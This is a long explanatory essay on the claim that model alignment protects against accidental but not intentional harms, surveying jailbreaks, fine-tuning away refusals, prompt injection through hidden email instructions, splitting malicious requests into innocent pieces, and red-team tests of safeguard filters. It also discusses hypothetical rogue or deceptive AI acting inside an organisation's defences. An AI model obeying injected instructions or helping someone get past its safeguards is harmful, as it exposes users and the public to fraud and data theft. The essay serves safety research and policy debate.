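# "Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones": the AI Snake Oil argument and the evidence for it

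## What the 2023 essay claims

Model alignment means changing an AI model itself so that it behaves as its developer intends. For large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, this is mostly extra training that makes the model follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. In early December 2023, Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Seth Lazar argued in *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones* that this training protects ordinary users well against unintended harm but does not defend against an attacker with some skill or money.

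Narayanan is a professor of computer science at Princeton, where Kapoor was a doctoral student, and the two wrote a newsletter called AI Snake Oil. Lazar, a philosopher, joined them for this essay. His lab's notice, *AI Snake Oil post on Model Alignment* (2023), is dated 2 December. The newsletter is now called AI as Normal Technology, a change Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) announced in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*.

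The essay responds to an argument about jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to answer requests its developer trained it to refuse. Users had found a great many by late 2023, and some commentators concluded that alignment was falling behind the models' abilities and that drastic steps, such as a pause in development, were needed. The best-known call for a pause, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), asked laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, arguing that not even the creators of such systems could "reliably control" them. The letter does not mention jailbreaks, but journalists treated them as evidence of this lack of control. On ChatGPT's first anniversary, Gizmodo described users who got past its restrictions by asking it to act in a play, and concluded that the companies "seem unable to control them".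 The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with superintelligent AI, still interprets jailbreaks this way. *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*, a MIRI memo that cites work from 2026, lists them among the signs that developers have little control.

Some people worried about superintelligence had already rejected that inference. *Stop posting prompt injections on Twitter*, a February 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, treated jailbreaks as misuse, in which a clever user works hard to make the model do something and succeeds. One commenter replied that the company had trained the model to refuse, so the model was at least misaligned with the company. Narayanan and his co-authors ask who gets hurt and whether a better-aligned model would have prevented the harm, but they don't really settle whether a jailbreak counts as misalignment.

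### How RLHF made chatbots sellable

The main alignment technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text, most of it from the internet, and this training doesn't reward it for being helpful or decent. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described how OpenAI changed this in GPT-3, its large model at the time. The company hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to sample prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several of the model's own answers to the same prompt. The team used those rankings to train a separate "reward model", which gives any answer a score estimating how much the contractors would like it. GPT-3 then answered tens of thousands of further prompts while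 an algorithm adjusted its parameters to raise that score.

The contractors preferred the answers of InstructGPT, the resulting model, to those of GPT-3 85% of the time. Retraining the largest version took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3. InstructGPT produced about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respect, about as much without that request, and much more when the prompt asked for toxicity. It did no better than GPT-3 on two standard tests of bias. RLHF had mainly taught the model to do what people asked, and Ouyang and colleagues wrote that its compliance with harmful instructions was perhaps its greatest limitation. The same method can train a model to refuse if it is given different preferences, but they left that for later versions of the model.

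The essay's first claim is that alignment has "largely solved" the problem of models producing toxic text for unsuspecting users. It points to GPT-3's earlier behavior as a contrast. *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models* (Abid, Farooqi and Zou, 2021) reports that when GPT-3 was given the words "Two Muslims walked into a" 100 times, 66 of its completions contained violence, against roughly 15% when the prompt named Christians. GPT-3 could already write a passable homework essay, but a company could hardly offer it to schoolchildren. According to the essay, RLHF removed that obstacle and so created an industry. Users now had to make a deliberate effort to get toxic output, which let developers disclaim some of the responsibility for it.

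Their other example is Galactica, a Meta model trained on 48 million scientific papers, which they remember for "biased nonsense". Meta withdrew the public demo on 17 November 2022 after three days, and ChatGPT appeared two weeks later. The contrast between the two models is less clear than they suggest. According to VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023), the outcry was mostly about fluent falsehoods, some of them offensive, and ChatGPT produced fluent falsehoods too. Joelle Pineau, who led AI research at Meta, told VentureBeat that the public had taken a research demo for a finished product. The way the models were presented and what people expected of them probably explain part of the difference in reception.

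"Largely solved" also overstated the evidence available at the time. *Muslim-Violence Bias Persists in Debiased GPT Models* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2023) repeated the GPT-3 experiment on its successors. InstructGPT gave few violent completions, but the rate rose several-fold when the prompt used names common in a religion instead of naming the religion itself. ChatGPT's bias was many times stronger than InstructGPT's, though still weaker than the original GPT-3 result, partly because this team counted violence more strictly. The improvement was real and commercially decisive, but shallower than "solved" suggests. Narayanan and his co-authors also caution that RLHF is hard to get right, that some aligned chatbots have done harm anyway, and that a purely technical fix is probably not enough for agents that act on their own.

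### A state, a scammer and a teenager

The rest of the argument depends on where a defence operates. Model alignment is part of the model's parameters and is copied with them. System-level safeguards, such as filters, account monitoring and identity checks, belong to the company that runs the model and protect only what passes through its servers. Downstream defences, such as email scanners, software patches and laboratories' screening of DNA orders, operate where the harm would occur. They work whichever model the attacker used, and even if the attacker used none.

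A government that wants to find unknown flaws in other countries' software does not need ChatGPT, because its agencies can train their own model without refusals. Nothing OpenAI does to its own model affects them. The remaining defence is for the software's owners to find and fix the flaws first. Kapoor and Narayanan held to this view in 2026, writing in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that adversaries, especially states, can match the most advanced systems within months.

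A scammer who wants text for fraudulent websites cannot train a model, but he can download an open-weight one. Developers of these models publish the parameters, so anyone can run and retrain them on their own machine. This retraining, called fine-tuning, can remove refusals in much the same way that RLHF added them. The scammer can also pay someone to do it or download a version that has already been modified. Once he runs the model himself, the provider's filters and monitoring no longer apply. Research in 2023 suggested that fine-tuning could undo the alignment of closed models too. The authors argue that even a worldwide ban on new open models would come too late, because those already released are good enough for scams and disinformation. The remaining defense is to catch the fraud where it reaches victims, on websites, in inboxes and on social media.

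The essay's second claim is therefore that model alignment is "pointless" against anyone who can program or has a little money to spend. But the two cases, a state that can build the leading model it needs and a scammer who can't build one but doesn't need it, leave out some attackers. A small criminal group hunting for new software flaws, for example, may need a leading model and be unable to train it. How much protections on closed models hinder that group depends on how far open models lag behind. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the lag at 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability, and links powerful downloadable models to many misuse incidents. Protections on a closed model could therefore give defenders some extra months. Kapoor and Narayanan conceded in 2026 that restricting access might help in the short run, but they would rather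 put the effort into making hospitals, power grids and other weak targets harder to attack.

The teenager is a different sort of adversary. He wants to bully a classmate with dozens of messages that seem to come from different people, but he will not install an open model and modify it. He uses a product, so the company that makes it has several chances to stop him. The model may refuse. Some tricks for getting around a refusal depend on changing the model's "temperature", a setting for how randomly it picks words, and most chatbots don't let users change it. Others depend on pasting in a strange string of characters, which the company can search for in its logs before acting against the account. App stores could require such monitoring. These defenses are imperfect, but they don't need to be perfect to stop someone with so little patience.

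The third claim is that alignment is one of many lines of defence against casual adversaries and that it strengthens the others, presumably because a user who has to try ten unusual phrasings leaves evidence of the attempts. *Controlling Large Language Model Outputs* (Ji, Goldstein and Lohn, 2023), a Georgetown University primer published the same month, likewise found that whether controls work often depends on how dedicated the user is. The essay's third claim is now close to standard advice. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) suggests "defence-in-depth", for example combining a safety-trained model with input and output filters and further monitoring.

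### Software security or content moderation

Narayanan and his co-authors think people judge how alarming a jailbreak is by analogy, and often pick the wrong one. In software security, a single failure can be catastrophic and irreversible. In content moderation, which means removing bad posts from social media, a single failure usually does little damage, though many together can do a lot. Moderators also mostly react after the fact. For a chatbot that only produces text, they prefer the comparison with moderation, and by that standard alignment looks good. An aligned model can recognise some harmful uses that its developers never listed. When it fails, the company can still go through the logs and block the offender, which is roughly where social media companies started.

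The essay uses a different analogy for assistants with access to private data, such as Google's Bard once Google had connected it to Gmail and Docs. The danger there is prompt injection, in which an attacker sends an email with instructions hidden in the text. When the victim asks the assistant to deal with the inbox, the model reads those instructions along with the victim's request and may obey them, for instance by sending private data to the attacker. The victim did nothing unusual, and no one can get the data back. The essay calls relying on alignment as the main protection here "extremely dubious". That judgement has held up. Eric Rescorla's working draft *AI Security Policy* (2026) states that anyone who can supply input to a model can deliberately make it misbehave, and that no one yet knows how to remove the risk entirely.

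The reasoning about states and scammers does not extend to prompt injection. Those attackers can switch from an aligned model to another one, but someone who sends a malicious email needs the victim's own assistant to misbehave. A more robust model would stop even a skilled attacker. The argument against relying on alignment here is that it breaks too easily, which is true of present techniques but could change.

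### How much the authors claim

The essay's conclusion covers RLHF, fine-tuning on example answers, and the standing instructions that developers place before a user's text. It doesn't cover filters run by a separate model, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates as very effective against both accidents and misuse, though still open to some attacks. That exclusion matters for an attacker who uses a commercial product, but not for the scammer with a downloaded model, who no longer faces those filters.

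The authors also allow that changes to a model's original training might hold up better than anything added afterwards, though they would make the model somewhat less capable. Ji and colleagues cite an experiment in which filtering the training text made harmful output less likely but also lowered scores on standard tests. By 2026 the international report listed data curation as a useful way to build open-weight models that lack harmful capabilities and resist harmful retraining, though curation errors and the scale of the data remain problems. Curation seems better suited to removing specialised knowledge, such as how to handle a pathogen, than to preventing scams, which require little more than the ability to write a convincing message.

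The essay advises against relying on model alignment to address catastrophic risks "until and unless there are fundamental breakthroughs", and a footnote applies the same view to AI that goes rogue. This condition is hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument, because a breakthrough could make refusals impossible to train away but would not stop a state from training its own model without them.

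The essay's wording supports two readings. On the modest reading, alignment is insufficient by itself. The authors call it "extremely useful in the broader context of product safety" and write that it raises the bar for adversaries. On the strong reading, alignment is irrelevant against anyone serious. The authors call the fact that skilled adversaries can defeat RLHF "irrelevant", because alignment was never "a viable strategy" against them. They also use the word "pointless" in a heading, though the text under it says only that alignment "may be useless" against the scammer. The title goes further than either reading, since the authors think alignment helps against the teenager's bullying, which is intentional.

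Kapoor and Narayanan have since leaned towards the modest version. In the March 2024 companion piece, *AI safety is not a model property*, they deny that aligning models is useless, and in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, from April 2025, they credit it with making attacks harder for casual attackers. Few people dispute that much. The strong version also requires that a determined adversary can cheaply get another model good enough for the job, and that the added difficulty barely hinders him.

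## The argument that models lack context, and the replies to it

In March 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI safety is not a model property*, which makes an argument that would hold even if nobody could break a model's refusals. It concerns requests that a well-behaved model has no reason to refuse. The main example is phishing, in which a fraudster emails someone a link or attachment that steals passwords or installs malicious software. The email can be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline at work. The malicious content is on the web page behind the link, which the fraudster doesn't need to show the model. In small tests, Narayanan and Kapoor found that language models could write persuasive phishing emails tailored to a particular person using public information.

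The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Whether a text or a piece of advice does harm often depends on who asked for it and what they do with it next.
2. A person with bad intentions can keep those facts from the model.
3. The model can act only on the information it receives, so it has to treat the fraudster's request like the same request from a marketing department.
4. Therefore it must either help both of them or refuse both of them.

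The essay calls jailbreaks "potentially fixable", but a fraudster doesn't need a jailbreak to get a polite email. Neither does a propagandist who asks for accurate summaries of news stories and adds the misleading framing himself. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading posts contributed 50 times as much to vaccine hesitancy as false ones. Someone making a biological weapon would mostly ask general questions about laboratory work, so a developer could be sure of not helping only by blocking all bioengineering questions. Homework raises the same problem without any malice, since a model can't tell whether a teacher set the question.

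How much this matters depends on what it costs to refuse everybody. Suppose a share *p* of the people making some request mean harm, each of them would do damage *H* with the answer, and everyone else would gain a benefit *B*. Refusing them all makes sense when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*B*. For email the right-hand side is huge. For sexual images of children, one of the essay's two exceptions, there is no legitimate benefit to lose, because the content is harmful whatever anyone does with it. (The other exception is copyrighted text that a model has memorised.)

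The essay originally listed intimate images made without consent as another exception. A reader pointed out that the model doesn't know whether the person shown has consented, and the essay now has a footnote agreeing that this is an example of its rule. Many developers refuse to generate any nudes, which the essay considers a worthwhile tradeoff. Pathogens are harder to classify, because *p* is tiny and *H* could be enormous. The essay's demand for certainty seems too strict here. A developer might block only the most dangerous questions and accept that some attackers will work around this.

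### What the authors recommended

*H* should include only the damage an attacker couldn't have done without the model. One of the four recommendations in *AI safety is not a model property* is to judge releases by their marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to that already posed by existing models and other technology. Narayanan and Kapoor had helped a larger group develop a framework for assessing marginal risk. By their account, open models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws but a substantial amount in the production of intimate images without consent.

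They also recommend relying mainly on downstream defences against misuse. Their other two proposals concern red teaming, in which testers try to get harmful results from a model. They argue that it is pointless to ask whether anyone can misuse a model, because the answer is always yes. They want testers to find out what attackers have newly become able to do, such as automating a whole intrusion from scanning social media to hiding traces, so that defenders get a warning. They also want outsiders to lead this work, because a developer has reason not to look: if it built an excellent hacking system from its own model, it would have to admit that it was releasing the model anyway.

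The essay counts the provider's ability to check its logs as a safety advantage of closed models. The logs for one account may hold hundreds of requests, and an investigator can compare them with an attack that has already happened. The provider therefore has some of the context that the model lacks, so the argument is stronger against judging requests one at a time than against everything a provider might do.

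### From "potentially fixable" to "inherent"

In 2023 Narayanan and colleagues left open whether alignment had intrinsic limits. By April 2025, in *AI as Normal Technology*, written for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor called the brittleness of refusals "inherent" and unlikely to be fixable. They attributed it to models' lack of context, which explains why a model will write a phishing email, but not why a clever user can talk it into giving a bomb recipe it would normally refuse. The context argument therefore doesn't show that jailbreaks are permanent, though they may be.

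The 2025 version of the phishing example also supports the argument less clearly. The attacker scans social media profiles, picks targets, writes personalised messages and then uses the passwords he has harvested to exploit compromised accounts. The essay says that none of these tasks is inherently malicious, but the last one plainly is. Its better point is that the overall plan exists only in the attacker's own program, which calls the model for one step at a time.

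Hiding a plan in this way takes work, however, because the attacker has to know which innocent-looking pieces to ask for and then put them together himself. If he instead hands the whole campaign to an AI agent, he gives the agent much of the context. The context argument therefore applies best to fairly skilled attackers, and less well to a novice who needs the model to do the planning.

### Is safety sometimes a model property?

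In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe, who writes about AI and law, argued that the claim was too broad. He thought the essay made important points along with some incorrect ones. In his view, it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model and sometimes on the surrounding system or the setting in which people use it, and choosing well takes skill. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that they allowed for exceptions and denied that alignment was useless. They and O'Keefe would still disagree about how many exceptions there are, and no general principle will settle that.

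Another Knight First Amendment Institute essay finds many of their criticisms "compelling" and proposes starting from the harm and working back to the places where someone could prevent it. Its example is Hurricane Katrina. The authorities responded to the broken levee with a $14.5 billion flood control system, although weakened public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the harm. The example also supports keeping safeguards in the model, since levees still need to hold even when other things contribute to the harm.

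Some readers of the AI as Normal Technology newsletter took this point further in the comments. One wrote that the essay confuses the claim that a model's properties are not enough to ensure safety with the claim that they cannot be a source of danger. Several asked about a model that does something malicious without anyone requesting it. The best answer is that the essay says it is mainly about misuse. But the readers are right about its title and its closing reference to the "myth" of safety as a model property, because neither is limited to misuse.

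One of them, a law teacher, observed that people misuse planes and medicines too, and that regulators still require both to be safe in ordinary use. Safety engineering partly supports each side. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) explains that the same humanoid robot poses different risks in a care home and in a factory, so engineers assess it in its setting. The properties of its parts still matter, because engineers use that assessment to set requirements for them, including how reliable the critical ones must be.

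A commenter also objected to the focus on marginal risk, arguing that a company has good reasons to make its model safer than the open internet, even if the model adds little to what people can find there. That seems right as advice to a company, but refusing a request prevents little harm if the attacker can use a search engine instead. A more serious problem with marginal risk is that the baseline includes existing models, so ten releases could each add a little risk and together add a lot.

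### Supplying the missing context

Wybitul (2025) accepts in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* that models lack real-world context and that making them resistant to jailbreaks wouldn't provide it. The paper's example is a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. The question might come from a vaccine researcher or from someone who has broken down a request for an immune-evading virus into harmless-looking parts.

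Wybitul proposes verifying users before models help them with sensitive topics. The provider would sort these topics into categories and set a check for each, perhaps proof of identity for moderately risky material and a biosafety certificate for the riskiest. A classifier would examine the model's output, and the system would refuse, answer or keep a closer log depending on the user's credentials. Identity checks cost less than $2 per user. Even a crude system that required verification for every question about pathogens would affect only about 0.85% of queries, according to an estimate based on Anthropic's usage data.

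Nobody has tested the proposed scheme as a whole. A certificate shows what someone is qualified to do, which is some evidence of their purpose but not proof, and a malicious insider would pass. Researchers in countries without the right certificates might lose access. The scheme would not affect a person running an open-weight model at home.

OpenAI has introduced something similar for computer security, where both fixing a flaw and exploiting it start with finding it. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*, the programme began in February 2026 with automated identity checks, and by April the company was extending it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. GPT-5.4-Cyber is a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses less when the security work is legitimate. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*, an application form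 for businesses and security professionals, asks for identification and professional use-case information, but notes that such measures are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

Narayanan and Kapoor had anticipated part of this answer. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they agreed that a model could judge intentions better if it had, for example, a user's web search history. But they objected that this would violate least privilege, the security rule that each part of a system gets only the access it needs, and would create new ways to steal personal data. This is a good objection to a model that reads its users' files, but a much weaker one to an identity check, whose result can reach the system as a yes or no. The provider would still hold a record linking named people to sensitive questions, and Wybitul lists surveillance and leaks among the risks.

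Google DeepMind's strategy, set out in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), includes both kinds of measure. The company first tests whether a model has dangerous capabilities. If it does, the company trains it to refuse harmful requests, monitors its use, restricts the riskiest abilities to vetted users and protects the parameters from theft. Red teams then attack these safeguards in combination. They get advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards, because a real attacker might put in more effort than they can. The strategy also uses AI to strengthen society's defences, for instance by patching critical infrastructure quickly.

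Shah and colleagues call alignment "a property of the model" when discussing AI that knowingly acts against its developer's intent, but for misuse they rely on the layers together. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept nearly every item on DeepMind's list, but they disagree about the order of priority. DeepMind tries above all to keep attackers away from dangerous capabilities, while Narayanan and Kapoor assume that attackers will get them.

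### Whether protection against rogue AI is "moot"

A footnote to the 2023 essay extends the argument to AI that seeks power or deceives people. Narayanan and colleagues see no reason to think such an AI would ever be more capable than people using AI to do harm. They argue that society will have to prepare for well-funded malicious users long before it faces a rogue AI. In their view, alignment won't stop those users, so whether it would stop a rogue AI is "moot".

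This follows only if whatever stops the people will also stop the AI. The 2025 essay argues that stronger infrastructure and cybersecurity do protect against misaligned systems too. But a misaligned model may already be inside the defences, for example if a hospital has given its passwords to an AI assistant. The model wouldn't have to be cleverer than a human attacker to do damage there, and training that made it less likely to act against the hospital would be worth having even if it did nothing to stop a foreign government. The body of the 2023 essay supports this reply, since it predicts that alignment will matter more as AI systems gain autonomy.

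AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* makes a related reply to the 2025 essay. The group expects AI to start improving itself in a rapid loop within two to ten years. It agrees that monitoring and other outside controls are valuable while AI is close to human level, but thinks the comparison with phishing fails for far more capable AI. It argues that ordinary cybersecurity assumes some parts of the system, such as the spam filter, are friendly, which intelligence agencies can't do. The CIA still has to worry that its employees are Russian spies, however good its computer security is, and checking their loyalty is the equivalent of alignment.

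Narayanan and Kapoor's best answer is that organisations extend trust gradually. An organisation would stop using a robot that stole paperclips when told to fetch them quickly, long before giving it control of anything important. The pair regard deception as an engineering problem and expect AI to help detect it. The AI Futures Project grants that outside controls might work indefinitely if AI stayed as limited as they expect, so much of the dispute is about how capable AI will become. The spam filter example raises a more immediate problem for Narayanan and Kapoor, because they want defenders to rely heavily on AI, and defenders will need AI they can trust.

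### Resilience, and who pays for it

Narayanan and Kapoor advocate resilience, the capacity of a society or system to withstand harm and recover from it. Their fullest recent defence of it is their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a reply to the writer Derek Thompson. Thompson accepted their view that AI would change the economy slowly but thought its dangers justified "extraordinary" government action. The pair concede that slow adoption doesn't protect against misuse, since an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to change how they work. The risk of misuse depends instead on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more.

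They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on anticipated harm, burdens people who didn't cause the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. Treaties, inspections and occasional military force backed nuclear controls, which worked as well as they did because enriched uranium is hard to obtain. AI has no comparable bottleneck. Restrictions that gain only a few months would have to keep expanding, to open-weight models and perhaps even to the movement of researchers. They would also depend on a single barrier, so one breakthrough in cheap training could undo them.

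Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is software security. Automated tools have long found flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone could download them. Defenders used these tools more effectively than attackers did, partly because they had deeper access to their own systems. The precedent is weaker for AI that can also exploit the flaws it finds, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier transitions were painful. At one stage, 15-year-olds could knock major websites offline. To protect weak targets, they want AI-assisted testing and rewards for people who report flaws. To protect against biological attacks, they want better screening of synthetic DNA orders and closer tracking of dangerous materials.

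These defences take money and effort, mostly from people who didn't build the models. The 2026 essay presents it as an advantage of resilience that AI companies bear none of the costs. *AI safety is not a model property* had treated this as a problem, saying that defences away from the model "impose a great cost on the rest of society". For example, everyone now has to learn that a realistic video may be fake. Narayanan and Kapoor thought developers had a moral responsibility to bear some of these costs, but saw no legal way to make them do so. They proposed that anyone hosting a model should have to monitor and report misuse.

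By 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor were calling governments' record on resilience underwhelming. Building resilience takes legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a company without any of these. This makes the case against restrictions less decisive than it looks, because resilience may not arrive in time. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that testing models before release could give defenders longer to prepare. O'Keefe raised a different doubt in a May 2024 post, whose title states that wide access to "defense-dominant technologies can still increase risk". This could happen if well-run companies repair their systems within days while a small hospital takes a year.

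In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) reach a partly similar position. They expect controls on models to weaken as training gets cheaper. Computing for GPT-3's training cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. They therefore urge more work on adaptation, or reducing the harm from AI capabilities that have already spread.

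They also use phishing as an example. A company can make its employees' contact details harder to find, so fewer attacks begin. It can train staff to spot suspicious messages and require a colleague's approval before anyone opens the most sensitive files, so fewer attacks succeed. It can also leave misleading documents on its servers to make what a thief takes less valuable.

But Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to changing models and limiting access, and they want companies to release their most advanced systems in stages to give society more time to adjust. Some harms may be irreversible by the time anyone responds. They note that measures against smoking came decades after its dangers were widely understood.

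## Controlled tests of safeguards and of what AI adds to an attacker

Since 2023, several teams have measured how much work it takes to defeat safeguards, which partly determines whether safeguards are "pointless" against determined adversaries. They mostly tested complete commercial systems, with filters and other protections around the model. The 2023 essay's definition of alignment excludes those protections, so a good result for a filter wouldn't contradict the essay's main claim, but it would weaken the further suggestion that the only defence left is at the place where harm occurs.

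### Filters around the model

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that Anthropic trained to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team wrote a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, which they call a constitution, and used a language model without safety training to generate examples of each. They trained two more models on these examples. One checks what the user asks, and the other scores Claude's answer as it appears and can stop it partway through.

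The team invited 405 people to attack an early version and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly every dangerous question in a field. The team estimates that participants spent more than 3,000 hours on ten forbidden questions. No one got answers to all ten that were even half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

That version refused many more requests than later ones, so the team trained a more practical one to block information about chemical weapons. In automated tests, Claude refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts with the new filters and 14% without them. The filters raised refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computing. The 3,000 hours of human attacks tested the earlier version, not the one with this small increase in refusals. Model alignment by itself stopped roughly 14% of the inputs meant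 to beat it, which supports the essay's view that it is a weak barrier.

Anthropic has since developed filters that need much less computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared four designs. Testers tried to get answers to eight forbidden questions past each one, and the paper counted a flaw as high-risk if a single method extracted detailed answers to more than five.

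| Design | High-risk flaws | Attempts | Ordinary queries refused | Added computing (older filters = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older filters | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Single filter reading request and answer together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage filter | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Final version | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final version begins with a probe, a simple calculation on Claude's internal activity that takes almost no compute. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second model for a closer look. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on this version, and none found a method that worked on all eight questions.

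The evidence that the final version costs less to run is stronger than the evidence that it is harder to break. Testers found one high-risk flaw in 198,000 attempts. They would have found about four at the older filters' rate and fewer than two at the two-stage filter's rate, so the result is only weak evidence of better security. Outside experts also found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage filter, although they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

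A bounty shows how far motivated people get in a limited time, and a state could put in more time. But Anthropic had invited these testers, whereas a criminal who makes thousands of attempts risks losing his account. Someone running his own copy of a model could leave out the filters, including the probe. The tests therefore show that a provider can seriously hinder someone who needs its model, but they don't show that alignment stops adversaries.

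### How safeguards compare across companies

Anthropic ran those tests on its own product. FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, compared four companies' safeguards in the summer of 2026. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 components of jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources. They combined these at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced tester used them to assemble another 500. They screened the attacks on a small sample, then ran the successful ones on a larger set of harmful requests about weapons and computer intrusion. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one of five fields.

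Of the 1,000 random attacks, 63 were universal against xAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at a cost of about $58 and $278 each. Of the tester's 500 attacks, 385 worked on Grok and 231 on Gemini. None of the 1,500 worked on Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the cost of finding a universal attack on either of those two models, if one exists, at more than $14,000.

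Almost any scammer could afford $58, but that figure assumes he already has FAR.AI's toolkit, so it is more useful for ranking models than for estimating what he would pay. The team checked whether the answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were accurate.

The two models that resisted the attacks may still be vulnerable to others. Timm and colleagues did not test methods that adapt to a model's responses, and these can work better against well-defended systems. In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic temporarily restricted the model. According to DIGIT, Anthropic said that other models, including GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerability.

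All the requests were harmful, so a system that blocked every question would get a perfect score, and at the time Fable 5 was blocking nearly all biology questions. The team also tried to exclude technical requests that an attacker could make look innocent by leaving out his purpose. That makes the scoring cleaner, but it means the leaderboard doesn't test the context argument, so a model could resist all 1,500 attacks and still write a polite email for a fraudster who hides his purpose.

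Timm and colleagues point out that an attacker whom one model refuses can try another. This is close to the essay's own argument, and it means that Anthropic's filters do more to prevent misuse of Claude than to protect the public. How much they protect the public depends on whether a weakly guarded model is good enough for the attacker's purpose. But the gap in safeguards between companies isn't inevitable. According to FAR.AI, every weakness it found belongs to a known type of attack that other developers already defend against.

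The UK government's AI Security Institute measures safeguards by how long its experts need to defeat them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released up to October 2025, and *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by one of its researchers, gives some of the figures. In six months, the time needed rose from 10 minutes for one model to 7 hours for another. Protection also varied by subject, with experts needing about 5 hours to defeat safeguards on biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content.

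The experts still broke every system they tested. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated attack that works even on the best-defended systems. Seven hours isn't much for a well-funded group that can hire such experts, so on this evidence the essay was right that safeguards don't stop the strongest adversaries it considers. But most criminals aren't experts in breaking AI systems, and for them the increase in the time required, from minutes to hours, could matter a great deal.

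Davies found almost no relationship between a model's general ability and its resistance to jailbreaks, with ability accounting for about 10% of the variation. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports the institute's explanation that resistance usually depends on how much effort the company has put into its defences.

### Protection that survives a download

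The leaderboard covers only closed models, so it doesn't measure what attackers can do with open models, which they can train to stop refusing harmful requests. According to Davies, open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed systems.

One alternative is to leave dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this by filtering text about dual-use biology out of the training data and training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. Protections added after training had generally failed within a few dozen steps of hostile retraining. The filtered models still substantially resisted it after 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text related to biological threats. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

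Filtering the training data changes the model itself, so the protection stays with any copy of the parameters. This is the best experimental support so far for the essay's suggestion about changing the original training. The protection has a large gap, however, because the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for instance through a search tool. An attacker with a good library and a capable model might therefore not be hindered much. Filtering also does nothing about models already released or those a state trains for itself.

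### What a language model adds in the laboratory

Breaking a safeguard is of little use to an attacker if the model can't tell him anything useful. Sceptics about AI and biological weapons often argue that the hard part is the practical work, not finding information. Early experiments seemed to support this view. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), describes an OpenAI test with 100 participants in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild and statistically insignificant advantage over the internet alone. An exercise by the research organisation RAND found no significant difference in viability between attack plans made with and without AI help. Both studies covered only planning and involved no laboratory work.

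By early 2025, models were performing much better on tests. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, notes that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether this would help beginners. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly gave half of them access to the internet and the other half access to the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. For eight weeks, participants worked without human guidance on tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

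Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. However, the models seemed to help people get started and progress further. The AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. In that group, 69% successfully grew cells, compared with 55% of the other group, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. People who used the models more heavily were no more likely to grow cells successfully. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

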